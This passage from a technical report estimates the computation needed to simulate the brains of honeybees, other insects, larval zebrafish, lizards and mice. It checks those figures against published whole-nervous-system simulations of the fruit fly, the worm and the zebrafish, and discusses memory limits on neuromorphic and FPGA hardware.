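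A honeybee's brain has a volume of about one cubic millimetre. Polilov and Makarova (2020), in *Constant neuropilar ratio in the insect brain*, measured 37 insect species and found a similar ratio in all of them, about three parts neuropil to two parts cell bodies. At that ratio, the bee has about 0.6 cubic millimetres of neuropil, or 6e8 cubic micrometres. The ratio is only approximate. It predicts 0.024 cubic millimetres of neuropil for the fly's brain volume of 0.04 cubic millimetres, but the measured figure is 0.0175.

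The bee estimate can use the synapse density from the fly, where the software detected 7.4 synapses per cubic micrometre. Measurements in the bee support a similar figure. In *Age-Related Plasticity in the Synaptic Ultrastructure of Neurons*, Groh, Lu and colleagues (2012) examined the mushroom bodies' input region, where incoming axons end in swellings called boutons. In one visual area of a foraging bee, they counted 65.9 boutons per 1,000 cubic micrometres, each with about 140 contacts onto other cells, which gives about 9.2 contacts per cubic micrometre.

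Newly emerged bees had the same density of 9.2, with 97 boutons in the same volume and about 95 contacts each. As a bee ages, this area expands by 40 per cent and the number of contacts rises in proportion. In the neighbouring smell area, the boutons are less tightly packed, but each has 30 to 60 per cent more release sites. If contacts increase in proportion to release sites, the density there is between 6.0 and 7.4, close to the fly's.

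| Method | Calculation | Synapses in the bee |
|---|---|---|
| Identified fly synapses per neuron | 613,000 × 391 | 2.4e8 |
| Detected fly synapses per neuron | 960,000 × 934 | 9.0e8 |
| Identified fly synapses per volume | 6e8 × 3.1 | 1.9e9 |
| Detected fly synapses per volume | 6e8 × 7.4 | 4.4e9 |
| Contacts in the bee's visual area | 6e8 × 9.2 | 5.5e9 |

A middle value of 2e9 is reasonable, and it is comparable with the fly's 5.45e7 because both leave out synapses on untraced twigs. The range runs from about an eighth of the middle value to nearly three times it. Even the high end could be too low, since the male fly map suggests that the older fly density misses many synapses. But the estimate could also be too high, because the parts of the mushroom bodies that Groh and colleagues studied may be unusually dense, and thick axons probably take up more of the bee's brain than of the fly's.

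A popular figure of one billion synapses also falls within this range, but the reasoning behind it is poor. *GPT-175bee*, a half-joking post on the forum LessWrong, multiplies about 140,000 mushroom body neurons by 7,000, the number of synapses on a human neuron. This makes the total too low by ignoring the rest of the brain and too high by giving each cell too many synapses. If the density of 9.2 applies to the whole input region, the roughly 170,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain receive about 1,400 contacts each there.

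### The estimate for the honeybee

At one operation per synapse per second, the bee's brain needs 2e9 FLOP/s. Simulating its neurons alone takes 3.8e9 to 9.8e9 FLOP/s with integrate-and-fire models and 9e11 with Hodgkin-Huxley models. The full estimate follows the same rules as the fly's and uses the same shares of graded synapses. Those shares may be slightly too high for the bee, because *Arthropod spatial cognition* puts only 430,000 of its 810,000 neurons (53 per cent) in the optic lobes.

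The bee's firing rate is less of a problem. Kenyon cells make up a much larger share of the bee's neurons than of the fruit fly's, perhaps 340,000 of 750,000. Even if they make 30 per cent of the synapses, the average rate falls only from about 9 spikes per second to 8, because the fast-firing cells still contribute most of that average. The table uses the same rates for both insects.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
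|---|---|---|---|
| Graded synapses | 3.9e6 × 200 = 7.8e8 | 4.0e8 × 200 = 8.0e10 | 2.3e9 × 600 = 1.4e12 |
| Spiking synapses | 4.5e7 × 3 = 1.4e8 | 1.6e9 × 10 = 1.6e10 | 3.2e9 × 20 × 5 = 3.2e11 |
| Neurons | 550,000 × 5,000 = 2.8e9 | 750,000 × 5,000 = 3.8e9 | 960,000 × 13,000 = 1.2e10 |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | **3.7e9** | **1.0e11** | **1.7e12** |

The bee's range of 4e9 to 2e12 FLOP/s is much wider than the fly's, mainly because nobody has counted the bee's synapses. The middle value of 1e11 is thirty times the fly's, although the bee has only about five times as many neurons. It may well be too high. Counting all the synapses between the same two neurons as one, at the fly's average of five per connection, would lower it to about 2e10. A much larger reduction is unlikely, because fly neurons with more synapses mostly have more partners, and only slightly more synapses per partner.

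The neuron model matters less for the bee than for the fly. Switching to Hodgkin-Huxley neurons raises the bee's middle total about tenfold, to 1e12, but raises the fly's about fiftyfold. Mapping even a few typical regions of the bee's brain would therefore narrow its estimate more than understanding its ion channels better would.

### Other insects

The honeybee has far more neurons than the average insect, and the fruit fly does not have the fewest. The table lists counts for several species and the computation that simple neurons would need, excluding synapses. Some counts include cells that are not neurons.

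| Insect | Cells or neurons in the brain | FLOP/s at 5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest wasps and beetles | about 10,000 or fewer | up to 5e7 |
| Desert harvester ant | about 90,000 | 4.5e8 |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | 7.0e8 |
| Mosquitoes, three species | 218,000 to 226,000 | 1.1e9 |
| Housefly | 340,000 | 1.7e9 |
| Honeybee worker | 613,000 to 960,000 | 3.1e9 to 4.8e9 |
| Honeybee drone | 1,150,000 | 5.8e9 |
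| Cockroach | 1,200,000 | 6.0e9 |
| *Centris pallida*, female | 1,440,000 | 7.2e9 |

Ants have few brain cells for their size compared with their relatives. The Arizona researchers say this is probably because workers do not fly and need less visual processing. By contrast, *Centris pallida*, a solitary desert bee, has more brain cells than a honeybee. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex‐ and Male‐Morph‐Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, counted 1.44 million in the average female and 0.89 million in the average male. Individuals ranged from 0.66 to 1.58 million, so even a perfect count for one bee could be off by a factor of two for another of the same species. About two-thirds of the female's cells and three-quarters of the male's were in the optic lobes, so the graded share matters for this species too.

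Counting nuclei does not work for the smallest insects. *Arthropod spatial cognition* mentions a wasp whose brain has only 215 neurons with nuclei. Most of its neurons lose their nuclei before adulthood but keep working, and the wasp can still fly and find hosts. Its brain has several thousand neurons in all, which would need a few times 1e7 FLOP/s at 5,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Counting only the neurons with nuclei would give about 1e6 FLOP/s.

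## Worked estimates for small fish, lizards and mice

The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate whose whole brain researchers have imaged finely enough to see individual synapses. For adult fish, lizards, shrews and mice, researchers get neuron counts from ground-up brains, and synapse counts are mostly guesses.

### Counting nuclei in a dissolved brain

The older way to count neurons is to slice the brain and count the cells on a sample of slices. *The Isotropic Fractionator as a Tool for Quantitative Analysis* explains that the main difficulty is possible double counting, because a nucleus that lies across a cut appears in two neighbouring slices. The isotropic fractionator, which biologists also used for the blended insect brains, doesn't use slices.

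Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, applied the method to female guppies. They ground up each piece of brain in a detergent solution, which breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole, and stained the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA. They counted the nuclei in at least six small samples of the mixed liquid and scaled the average up to the full volume. To find what share of the nuclei came from neurons, they added an antibody to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons but not in other cells, and checked at least 500 nuclei for it.

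Sampling the brain cells and identifying which are neurons together give a random error of only about 5 per cent in the guppy neuron count. Repeat samples of the guppy brains varied by 10 per cent or less, and *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports at most 15 per cent for hoofed mammals. Averaging six samples that vary by 10 per cent leaves an error of about 4 per cent. About two-thirds of the guppies' brain cells were neurons, and checking 500 nuclei measures that share to within about 2 percentage points, or 3 per cent of the neuron count.

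Systematic errors can be much larger. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* warns that grinding can damage nuclei and make the count too low. The NeuN antibody also misses some kinds of neuron, including the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum. In the fruit fly, the method seems to overcount, since Raji and Potter counted 43 per cent more neurons than the wiring diagram has. The method has a better record in mammals. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compared it with two others on the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee and found that all three agreed.

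Even so, two counts of the same species can differ widely. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) reports 70.9 million neurons for the mouse. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* (Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues, 2015) reports an average of 47.5 million in 19 male mice, and even the highest count, 63.6 million, was below the earlier figure. Some of the variation is probably measurement error. Counts of non-neuronal cells in the cerebellum varied twelvefold among these mice, all born in the same week, which is hard to explain by biology alone. A mouse neuron count is therefore accurate to within a factor of about 1.5, an error that is small compared with the uncertainty about the mouse's synapses.

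### From fish larva to mouse

Body size is a poor guide to neuron numbers. In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) counted neurons in 107 reptile species and 37 bird species, and combined the results with earlier counts to cover 251 species in total. Mammals and birds had about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same weight. A 3.9-kilogram Asian water monitor had 78 million neurons, only slightly more than the higher figure for the mouse. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile had about half as many as a goldcrest, a bird weighing 4.5 grams.

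By this ratio, a lizard that weighs as much as a mouse should have about 3.5 million neurons. Far fewer neuron counts exist for fish and amphibians. In 2022, Kverková and colleagues knew of counts for only two species of each. *Investigating Neotenic and Metamorphic Axolotl Brain Complexity* has since added a count for the axolotl, a salamander, but it covers only the telencephalon, the front part of the brain.

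Synapses per neuron can be estimated from how tightly each is packed:

synapses per neuron = synapses per milligram ÷ neurons per milligram

Electron microscopy typically shows 0.5 to 1 synapse per cubic micrometre of mouse cortex, or about 5e8 to 1e9 per milligram. The guesses in the table use this density for every animal except the zebrafish.

| Animal | Neurons in the brain | Synapses per neuron | Basis for the synapse figure |
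|---|---|---|---|
| Zebrafish larva | 116,000 to 140,000 | 210 to 340 | Counted |
| Axolotl, telencephalon only | 147,000 to 171,000 | no estimate | |
| Lizard of a mouse's weight | about 3.5 million (inferred) | 7,000 to 15,000 | Guessed |
| Guppy, adult female | 4.3 million | 550 to 1,100 | Guessed |
| Smoky shrew | 36 million | 5,000 to 10,000 in the cortex | Guessed |
| Mouse | 47 to 71 million | 2,900 to 5,900 | Guessed |
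| Asian water monitor | 78 million | no estimate | |

*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) reports that the shrew's cortex weighs about 0.1 grams and has 9.8 million neurons. Another 21 million are in its cerebellum. The lizard's figure is the least certain because it assumes that the lizard's brain is typical for a reptile, at an eighth the weight of a mouse's, and that it has the same synapse density as mouse cortex.

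The zebrafish figures come from electron micrographs. Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025), in *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, imaged the brain and the front of the spinal cord of a seven-day-old larva. Software found 187,053 cell bodies, and the researchers classed 116,000 of them as neurons because they had at least one synapse attached. The neuron count is a lower limit because the software often failed to connect a cell body to its branches. The draft map of a six-day-old larva from Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, a project with Harvard and Google, has about 140,000 neurons.

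Petkova and colleagues' software also detected 29.5 million synapses from axons onto dendrites and 9.5 million from axons onto other axons. About 15 per cent of these detections were false, which leaves about 33 million real synapses. Nobody has yet traced most of the axons back to their cell bodies, so how many of these synapses a model could merge is not yet known.

### Why calcium imaging does not give firing rates

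Most whole-brain recordings of zebrafish use calcium imaging. The fish carry a gene for a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, which enters a neuron when it spikes. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer et al., 2025) presents recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in one larva as a test for programs that predict brain activity. A FLOP estimate requires the number of spikes, which is much harder to recover than the changes in each neuron's brightness, which are all that the test requires.

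The glow takes a large fraction of a second or more to fade, and a microscope scanning the whole brain may return to each neuron only about once a second. Several spikes therefore merge into a single rise in brightness. The size of the rise depends on how much of the protein the cell contains, and the glow from one spike may be too faint to detect.

Researchers also usually divide each cell's brightness by its own baseline. Firing steadily at five spikes a second raises a neuron's baseline, so after the division its trace is as flat as a silent neuron's. To convert brightness into spikes, researchers have to image the same type of cell while recording it with an electrode. Voltage imaging could avoid this problem because it can detect single spikes, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has reached tens of thousands of neurons.

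Electrodes have sampled only some of the larva's cell types. Many neurons in the tectum, its main visual centre, fire less than once a second at rest. Nerve fibres from the lateral line, which senses water flow, often fire several times a second even in still water. The estimate below assumes an average of 2 spikes per second per neuron, with a range of 0.3 to 10, but this is a guess.

Electrodes in the mouse cortex often record averages of a few spikes per second, but they tend to miss neurons that rarely fire. Energy use provides a rough check. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, a mouse brain uses 2.9 times as much glucose per gram as a human brain. If synapses are equally dense in both brains and each signal takes the same energy, a mouse synapse is active about three times as often as a human one. Carlsmith's human range of 0.1 to 1 spike per second then becomes 0.3 to 3 for the mouse, and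 1 is a reasonable middle value.

### Temperature

A mouse keeps its brain at about 37 °C, but most fish, amphibians and reptiles are close to the temperature of their surroundings or depend on the sun to warm up. If firing rates fall by a factor of two or three for every 10 °C of cooling, as in the worm estimate, a zebrafish neuron that fires twice a second at 28 °C, a usual laboratory temperature, would fire 0.7 to 1 times a second at 18 °C. In a lizard that cools from 35 °C in the sun to 15 °C at night, rates would fall to between a quarter and a ninth of their daytime level.

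Not every neuron follows this rule, and some fire more when they cool. As with nematodes, species from cold places have partly adapted to the cold. Cooling also slows the voltage changes inside neurons, so a temperature correction should apply to the whole estimate, including the neuron term.

### The estimate for the larval zebrafish

The table uses a larva at laboratory temperature and the same costs per neuron as for the insects.

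| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5e7 × 0.3 = 7.5e6 | 3.3e7 × 2 = 6.6e7 | 7.8e7 × 10 × 5 = 3.9e9 |
| Neurons | 116,000 × 5,000 = 5.8e8 | 140,000 × 5,000 = 7.0e8 | 187,000 × 13,000 = 2.4e9 |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | **5.9e8** | **7.7e8** | **6.3e9** |

The low column excludes synapses between axons. The high column counts every cell body as a neuron, doubles the number of detected synapses in case the software missed half, and assumes five operations per spike for synapses that change with use.

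The table leaves out the eyes, where most retinal cells signal without spikes. If the two retinas have 3 million graded synapses, which is only a guess, and each synapse takes 200 FLOP/s, they add 6e8 FLOP/s and raise the middle total to about 1.4e9 FLOP/s. With the eyes included, the estimates for the larva range from 6e8 to 1e10 FLOP/s. The larva and the fruit fly have about the same number of neurons, but the larva's middle total is less than half the fly's because the fly estimate assumes many more graded synapses.

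Firing rates hardly affect this result. Even at 10 spikes per second, the larva's 33 million synapses would need only 3.3e8 FLOP/s, half of what its neurons need. The choice of neuron model matters far more, since Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would need 1.7e11 FLOP/s.

### The estimate for the mouse

Cotra estimates the mouse brain's computation at about 1e12 FLOP/s, based on Wikipedia's figure of 1e12 synapses. In a footnote, Cotra also assumes that mouse neurons fire about as often as human ones and that each spike at a synapse takes the same number of operations.

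Cotra's count of 1e12 synapses for a mouse is probably too high. The mouse brain in Herculano-Houzel's data weighs 0.416 grams, so 1e12 synapses would require an average of about 2.4 per cubic micrometre, including the white matter, which has very few. At 0.5 to 1 per cubic micrometre, the whole brain has 2e11 to 4e11. Scaling down the human brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses by mass, from 1,509 grams to 0.416, gives 3e10 to 3e11, which has a similar upper end. The table uses 3e11 as its middle value and 1e12 as its high value.

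| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e11 × 0.3 = 3.0e10 | 3e11 × 1 = 3.0e11 | 1e12 × 3 × 5 = 1.5e13 |
| Neurons | 4.7e7 × 5,000 = 2.4e11 | 7.1e7 × 5,000 = 3.5e11 | 7.1e7 × 13,000 = 9.2e11 |
| **Total (FLOP/s)** | **2.7e11** | **6.5e11** | **1.6e13** |

The middle value is about two-thirds of Cotra's figure, which falls well within the range of 3e11 to 2e13 FLOP/s. The agreement is partly luck, because Cotra's figure is probably based on about three times too many synapses and leaves out the separate computation in the neurons, and these two errors nearly cancel. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, the mouse estimate would be about 9e13 FLOP/s, well above either figure.

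Cotra also uses 1e11 FLOP/s for a hypothetical AI model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. The model is meant to be larger than a bee's brain and smaller than a mouse's, and Cotra later describes it as a tenth of the mouse's size. That is roughly consistent with the middle estimate for the mouse here, a tenth of which is 6.5e10. But the middle estimate for the bee is 1e11, so the model is no larger than the bee's brain. Merging the bee's repeated synapses would lower its estimate to 2e10, but its range would still extend far above the model's figure.

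### Where the human method starts to work

Cotra's rule of about one operation per synapse per second gives a reasonable estimate for the mouse and a very low one for the worm. The next table applies the rule to each animal and compares the result with the middle estimate. The guppy's row is a rough estimate based on an assumed 3.6e9 synapses with 2 spikes per second at each.

| Animal | One operation per synapse per second | Middle estimate (FLOP/s) | Estimate ÷ simple rule |
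|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 7.5e3 | 3.8e6 | about 500 |
| Fruit fly | 5.5e7 | 3.3e9 | about 60 |
| Honeybee | 2e9 | 1.0e11 | about 50 |
| Zebrafish larva, with eyes | 3.3e7 | 1.4e9 | about 40 |
| Guppy | 3.6e9 | 2.9e10 | about 8 |
| Mouse | 3e11 | 6.5e11 | about 2 |

Among these animals, the rule first comes close to holding in the mouse, and it should work about as well for a shrew. At 5,000 FLOP/s per neuron and one spike per second, synapses make up at least a third of the total once each neuron has 2,500 of them. The mouse has about 4,200 synapses per neuron, and the guppy has fewer than 1,250.

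The human method requires a brain with thousands of synapses per neuron, in which nearly all signals between neurons are spikes and each synapse receives about one spike a second. The honeybee has about 2,700 synapses per neuron by the middle estimate, but the method's result is still fifty times too low, because an assumed fifth of the bee's synapses carry graded signals and the rest receive about ten spikes a second.

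A small lizard may meet these conditions with only a few million neurons, because reptile neurons are less tightly packed and each has room for more synapses. The guppy has more than five times as many neurons per milligram as the mouse, which leaves less room for synapses on each neuron. If these guesses are right, neuron density is a better guide than neuron count to whether the human method will work.

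Even in the mouse, the method works better for some parts of the brain than for others. In the 19 mice that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues examined, about 60 per cent of the neurons were in the cerebellum. Most of these are granule cells, tiny neurons with about four inputs each, fewer than a typical worm neuron has. Counting only their inputs would miss nearly all the computation in a model that updates every granule cell each millisecond. About 69 billion of the human brain's 86 billion neurons are also in the cerebellum, but the others have enough synapses that the estimated total is not far off.

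## Checking the figures against simulations of whole nervous systems

Several teams now simulate all or most of a small animal's nervous system, so we can check the estimates against these simulations. If a simulation reproduces some behaviour, the computation it used was sufficient for that behaviour, though less might also have worked. Developers usually report how long a simulation took but not how many operations it performed, so most of the figures below come from counting the operations in each model's equations.

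### The fruit fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly's brain, using the wiring that Dorkenwald and colleagues mapped. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron whose two variables are its voltage and a synaptic input that fades over about 5 milliseconds. When a neuron spikes, the program waits 1.8 milliseconds, then adds the weight of each outgoing connection to the receiving cell's input. The team took nearly all the settings from earlier research and adjusted only one, the strength per synapse.

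Updating one neuron takes about eight operations: three multiplications, four additions or subtractions, and a comparison with the threshold. With the usual time step of 0.1 milliseconds, each neuron needs 80,000 FLOP/s and the whole brain about 1e10. Processing spikes adds little to this. The program merges all the synapses between the same two neurons, leaving about 15 million connections, which would need only 1.5e8 FLOP/s if every neuron fired ten times a second.

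The total of 1e10 FLOP/s is within the range of 1e9 to 4e10 estimated above for the fly's brain, and about three times the middle value. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the model updates its neurons ten times as often as the estimate assumes but has no graded synapses, which account for two-thirds of the middle estimate.

To test the model, the researchers activated the simulated taste neurons that detect sugar and checked whether MN9 fired. MN9 is a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. They compared the results with experiments on real flies, in which they used light to switch individual types of neuron on or off. They also tested the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were correct.

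That figure makes the model look slightly better than it is. In one large test, the team activated 106 cell types one at a time, and most had no effect on the proboscis. The model predicted 101 of the results correctly, but predicting "no effect" every time would have got 92 right. Excluding this test, the model's accuracy is 84 per cent. A test in which the team shuffled the connection weights provides stronger evidence. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the real weights, but in only one of 100 with shuffled weights.

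So 1e10 FLOP/s is enough to predict much of how these two circuits work, and probably more than enough. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sugar test with steps of 1 millisecond, which cuts the computation to about 1.1e9 FLOP/s. The average firing rates stayed close to those of the original model. Only about 0.3 per cent of the neurons fired, so a program that skipped inactive neurons could use even less computation. The saving would be smaller than 300-fold, because the roughly 400 active neurons send signals to many others that also need updating.

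The low figure covers only part of what a fly does. The model has no body and does not learn, and all its neurons are silent until someone stimulates them.

### Why memory is often the limit

Wang and colleagues ran the model on several systems. Brian 2 is a simulator that runs on ordinary processors, and STACS divides the work among parallel processes. Loihi 2 is Intel's neuromorphic chip, with many small processors that each have their own memory and send spikes to one another. The table shows how long each system took to simulate one second of brain activity.

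| System | Time step | FLOP for neuron updates | Time, sugar test | Time, every neuron firing 40 times a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian 2 | 0.1 ms | 1.1e10 | 4.4 s | 14 s |
| STACS, eight processes | 0.1 ms | 1.1e10 | 2.7 s | 26 s |
| Loihi 2, twelve chips | 0.1 ms | 1.1e10 | 0.054 s | 5.8 s |
| Loihi 2, twelve chips | 1 ms | 1.1e9 | 0.012 s | 4.8 s |

Brian 2 did about 2.5e9 useful operations per second in the sugar test, while a modern desktop processor has a peak speed above 1e11. On Loihi 2, with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, raising the firing rate from 0.5 to 40 spikes per second made the simulation thirty times slower but increased the arithmetic by only about 5 per cent. Most of the extra time was spent delivering spikes. The number of chips depended mainly on memory rather than arithmetic. Each small processor has only 128 kilobytes of memory for synapses, and the team's first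 way of storing the connections needed twenty chips instead of twelve.

Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, shows the problem more directly. Ye simulated the male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The chip simulates 100 milliseconds of activity in 87 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than real time. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the neurons need about 1.3e10 operations per second. (Both this chip and Loihi 2 use fixed-point numbers, which are simpler than floating-point ones, but the count is the same.)

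Each neuron's state takes up 41 bits. Reading and rewriting every state at every step would move 17 gigabytes a second, more than one byte for each operation, but the board's external memory can deliver only 2.56 gigabytes a second. Ye therefore compressed each state to 24 bits so that all of them fit in the small, fast memory on the chip. The circuit uses 136 of the chip's multipliers, which can do at most 1.1e10 multiplications a second. That is about twice what the model needs, so the circuit's peak speed is a fair guide to the model's computation.

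The peak speed of a graphics processor can be a very poor guide to how fast a program runs on it. Chips built for AI can often do a hundred or more operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from their main memory, so a program that needs a new byte for every operation would run at 1 per cent of the peak speed at most. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, that is about 240-fold for arithmetic, tenfold for memory and fivefold for the links between chips.

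Their figures for the mouse show how this can distort an estimate. They allow 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or about 1e14 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes for the whole brain. One Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia processor, is fast enough, with a peak speed above 1e15 FLOP/s, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the simulation would need four to seven of them. Taking their combined peak speed as the mouse's requirement would overestimate it at least fortyfold.

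The 1e14 figure is far above the middle estimate of 6.5e11 FLOP/s for the mouse. The upper end of the allowance per neuron is for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and even the lower end is sixty times the 5,000 FLOP/s used above. Max Schons, who co-wrote the report, allows even more in *Building Brains on a Computer*, which gives 1 to 10 million operations per second for a simple neuron. That is 12 to 125 times what the neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model use.

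Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a worm or fly brain would fit on one modern graphics processor, and Schons says that gaming hardware could run the fly's. Both are probably right, but their conclusions are weak evidence about the number of FLOP/s, because every estimate given above for the fly, including the one with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, is within the capacity of a processor with a peak of 1e14 FLOP/s.

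The amount of computation in such simulations also depends heavily on how the software handles synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive, instead of at every time step, reduces the total by a couple of orders of magnitude. The benefit shrinks when neurons fire more often. Loihi 2 was 82 times as fast as Brian 2 in the sugar test, but only 2.4 times as fast when every neuron fired 40 times a second.

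### Vision and movement in the fly

Shiu and colleagues' model treats every neuron as spiking, so it cannot test the estimate for graded synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues' (2024) model of the fly's visual system, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, comes closer because it simulates about 45,000 non-spiking neurons in 721 repeating columns. The researchers took the wiring from electron micrographs and trained the remaining settings until the network could detect motion in film clips. The simulated neurons then showed several properties of the real ones, including a preference for movement in particular directions.

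In the male fly's wiring, a neuron has about 150 connections on average after merging. At that average, and at 200 FLOP/s for each graded connection, the network would need:

45,000 × 150 × 200 = 1.4e9 FLOP/s

This figure is probably too high, because neurons in the optic lobes are small and have fewer connections than most. It suggests that about 1e9 FLOP/s is enough for the fly's motion vision, which involves about a third of the neurons in its brain. However, a separate artificial network converted the simulated neurons' activity into estimates of speed and direction, so the simulated neurons did not do the whole task.

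Ye's simulation also includes visual neurons, but we can learn little about fly vision from the test. Ye fed images of handwritten digits to 3,335 of the neurons and trained a simple readout on the spikes of 554 others. The readout identified 87 per cent of the digits, but a similar readout applied directly to the pixels usually does at least as well. The test is more useful as evidence about precision. Compressing the neurons' states changed the spikes so much that only 42 per cent matched the uncompressed version exactly, yet none of the 10,000 answers changed. A model that only has to produce the right output may therefore need much less precision than one that has to reproduce every spike.

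Models that include a body are harder to interpret. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two simulated flies with detailed bodies. One, NeuroMechFly, used Lappalainen and colleagues' visual network to follow another fly. The other, by Vaxenburg and colleagues, walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies. This second model shows that a controller without the fly's wiring can produce these movements, but it doesn't show how much computation the fly's own neurons would need.

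In 2026, researchers connected a simulation of the worm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained the combined system with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful movements. The system learned to walk realistically even though its wiring came from a different animal. Lifelike movement in a trained model is therefore poor evidence that the model's neurons work as the animal's do.

### The worm

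Simulations of *C. elegans* differ far more in how much computation they use than in what they reproduce. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) modelled the 279 neurons of the main nervous system, along with muscles and a body. When they injected current into some of the simulated neurons, the body made movements typical of the worm. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) describes a model that also covers the complete somatic nervous system and includes the body's interactions with its surroundings.

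OpenWorm's neural model, c302, includes all 302 of the worm's neurons. According to OpenWorm's design document *DD002* (2026), the model's default version uses Hodgkin-Huxley-type equations and graded synapses. The project aims for the simulated worm's crawling to come within 15 per cent of measurements from real worms. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation can produce basic locomotion, but that signals pass only from the neurons to the body, with no sensory feedback.

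BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team at the National Biomedical Imaging Center published in December 2024, includes feedback from the body and its surroundings. It simulates 136 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm moves in a realistic zigzag and follows chemical gradients. Zanichelli and colleagues say the simulated body runs in real time at 30 frames a second.

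| Model | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Worm | chemical synapses, gap junctions and neurons from the middle estimate | about 3e6 |
| c302, default version | 302 × 1,200,000 | 3.6e8 |
| BAAIWorm | 136 × 250 compartments × 6,000,000 | 2e11 |

These figures are rough, and none includes the computation needed to simulate the physics of the body. The first assumes one voltage per neuron and 100 updates a second for each synapse, and the second assumes ten updates per millisecond. The third assumes that an average neuron has half a millimetre of fibre, divided into 250 compartments, and that modelling 14 types of ion channel takes five times as much computation as the classic Hodgkin-Huxley model.

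On these assumptions, BAAIWorm uses more than 50,000 times as much computation as Dynamic Worm, but both mainly reproduce movement. This suggests that simple neuron models are enough for crawling, in line with the estimate of 1e6 to 2e7 FLOP/s for the whole worm. The comparison is not fair, though, because the teams had different aims and BAAIWorm also follows chemical gradients.

BAAIWorm's developers found that removing the neurons' fibres, or the connections between neurons, disrupted forward movement. This does not show that a worm model needs that much detail. They had tuned the model with those parts in place, so removing them would probably disrupt movement even if a simpler model, tuned without them, could crawl just as well.

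### Larval zebrafish

The larval zebrafish has no equivalent of the fly model yet. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a brainstem simulation by Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024), which has about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses and represents each neuron by its firing rate. It correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. At 100 updates a second and 2 FLOP per synapse, it would need 1.5e7 FLOP/s, but it covers only about 2.4 per cent of the brain's volume.

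Another program predicts the next frames of a video of activity across nearly the whole fish brain, recorded at about one frame per second, from the earlier frames. It does not simulate neurons. The size of such a network depends on the video's format and its designers' choices, so it is a poor guide to the computation that the fish's neurons perform.

### Missing data or missing computation?

No simulation has reproduced everything a worm does, despite decades of attempts. Schons argues that the obstacle is a lack of data rather than computing power. Even a simple neuron model has parameters that researchers must measure or infer, and the best recordings cover only about half of the worm's neurons. If computing power were the obstacle, the worm would need far more FLOP/s than estimated above.

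Schons adds that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons. At 1 million operations per second each, they would need 2e9 operations per second, which no chip of that decade could manage. But the broader point holds if each neuron needs only 5,000 FLOP/s. The worm's 302 neurons would then need 1.5e6 FLOP/s, which the fastest chips of the late 1980s could provide.

BAAIWorm uses a lot of computation but is based on few measurements. Its developers checked their neuron models against electrical recordings from five neurons and inferred the settings of the rest from cells with similar functions. Boyden and Körding also see a lack of data as the obstacle, but they say that tools for mapping, stimulating and recording the worm's neurons already work across its whole nervous system.

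Simeon and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra data could help. They trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions were good for about 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. In one type of network, doubling the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.6. If this trend continued, predicting 180 steps would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks predict neural activity, not behaviour, but the result shows that a lack of data was still limiting their performance.

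The comparison is clearer for the fly. Before a full wiring diagram existed, Higuchi and colleagues (2022) simulated about 20,000 neurons, roughly 15 per cent of the fly's total, with Hodgkin-Huxley models. They guessed many of the connections from how close the cells were to each other. At the usual ten updates per millisecond, this simulation takes about 2.4e10 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues say that such models had limited power to predict what particular neurons do. Shiu and colleagues used less than half as much computation and made much better predictions because they had the real wiring. When they shuffled the wiring, their model did the same amount of arithmetic but almost always failed.

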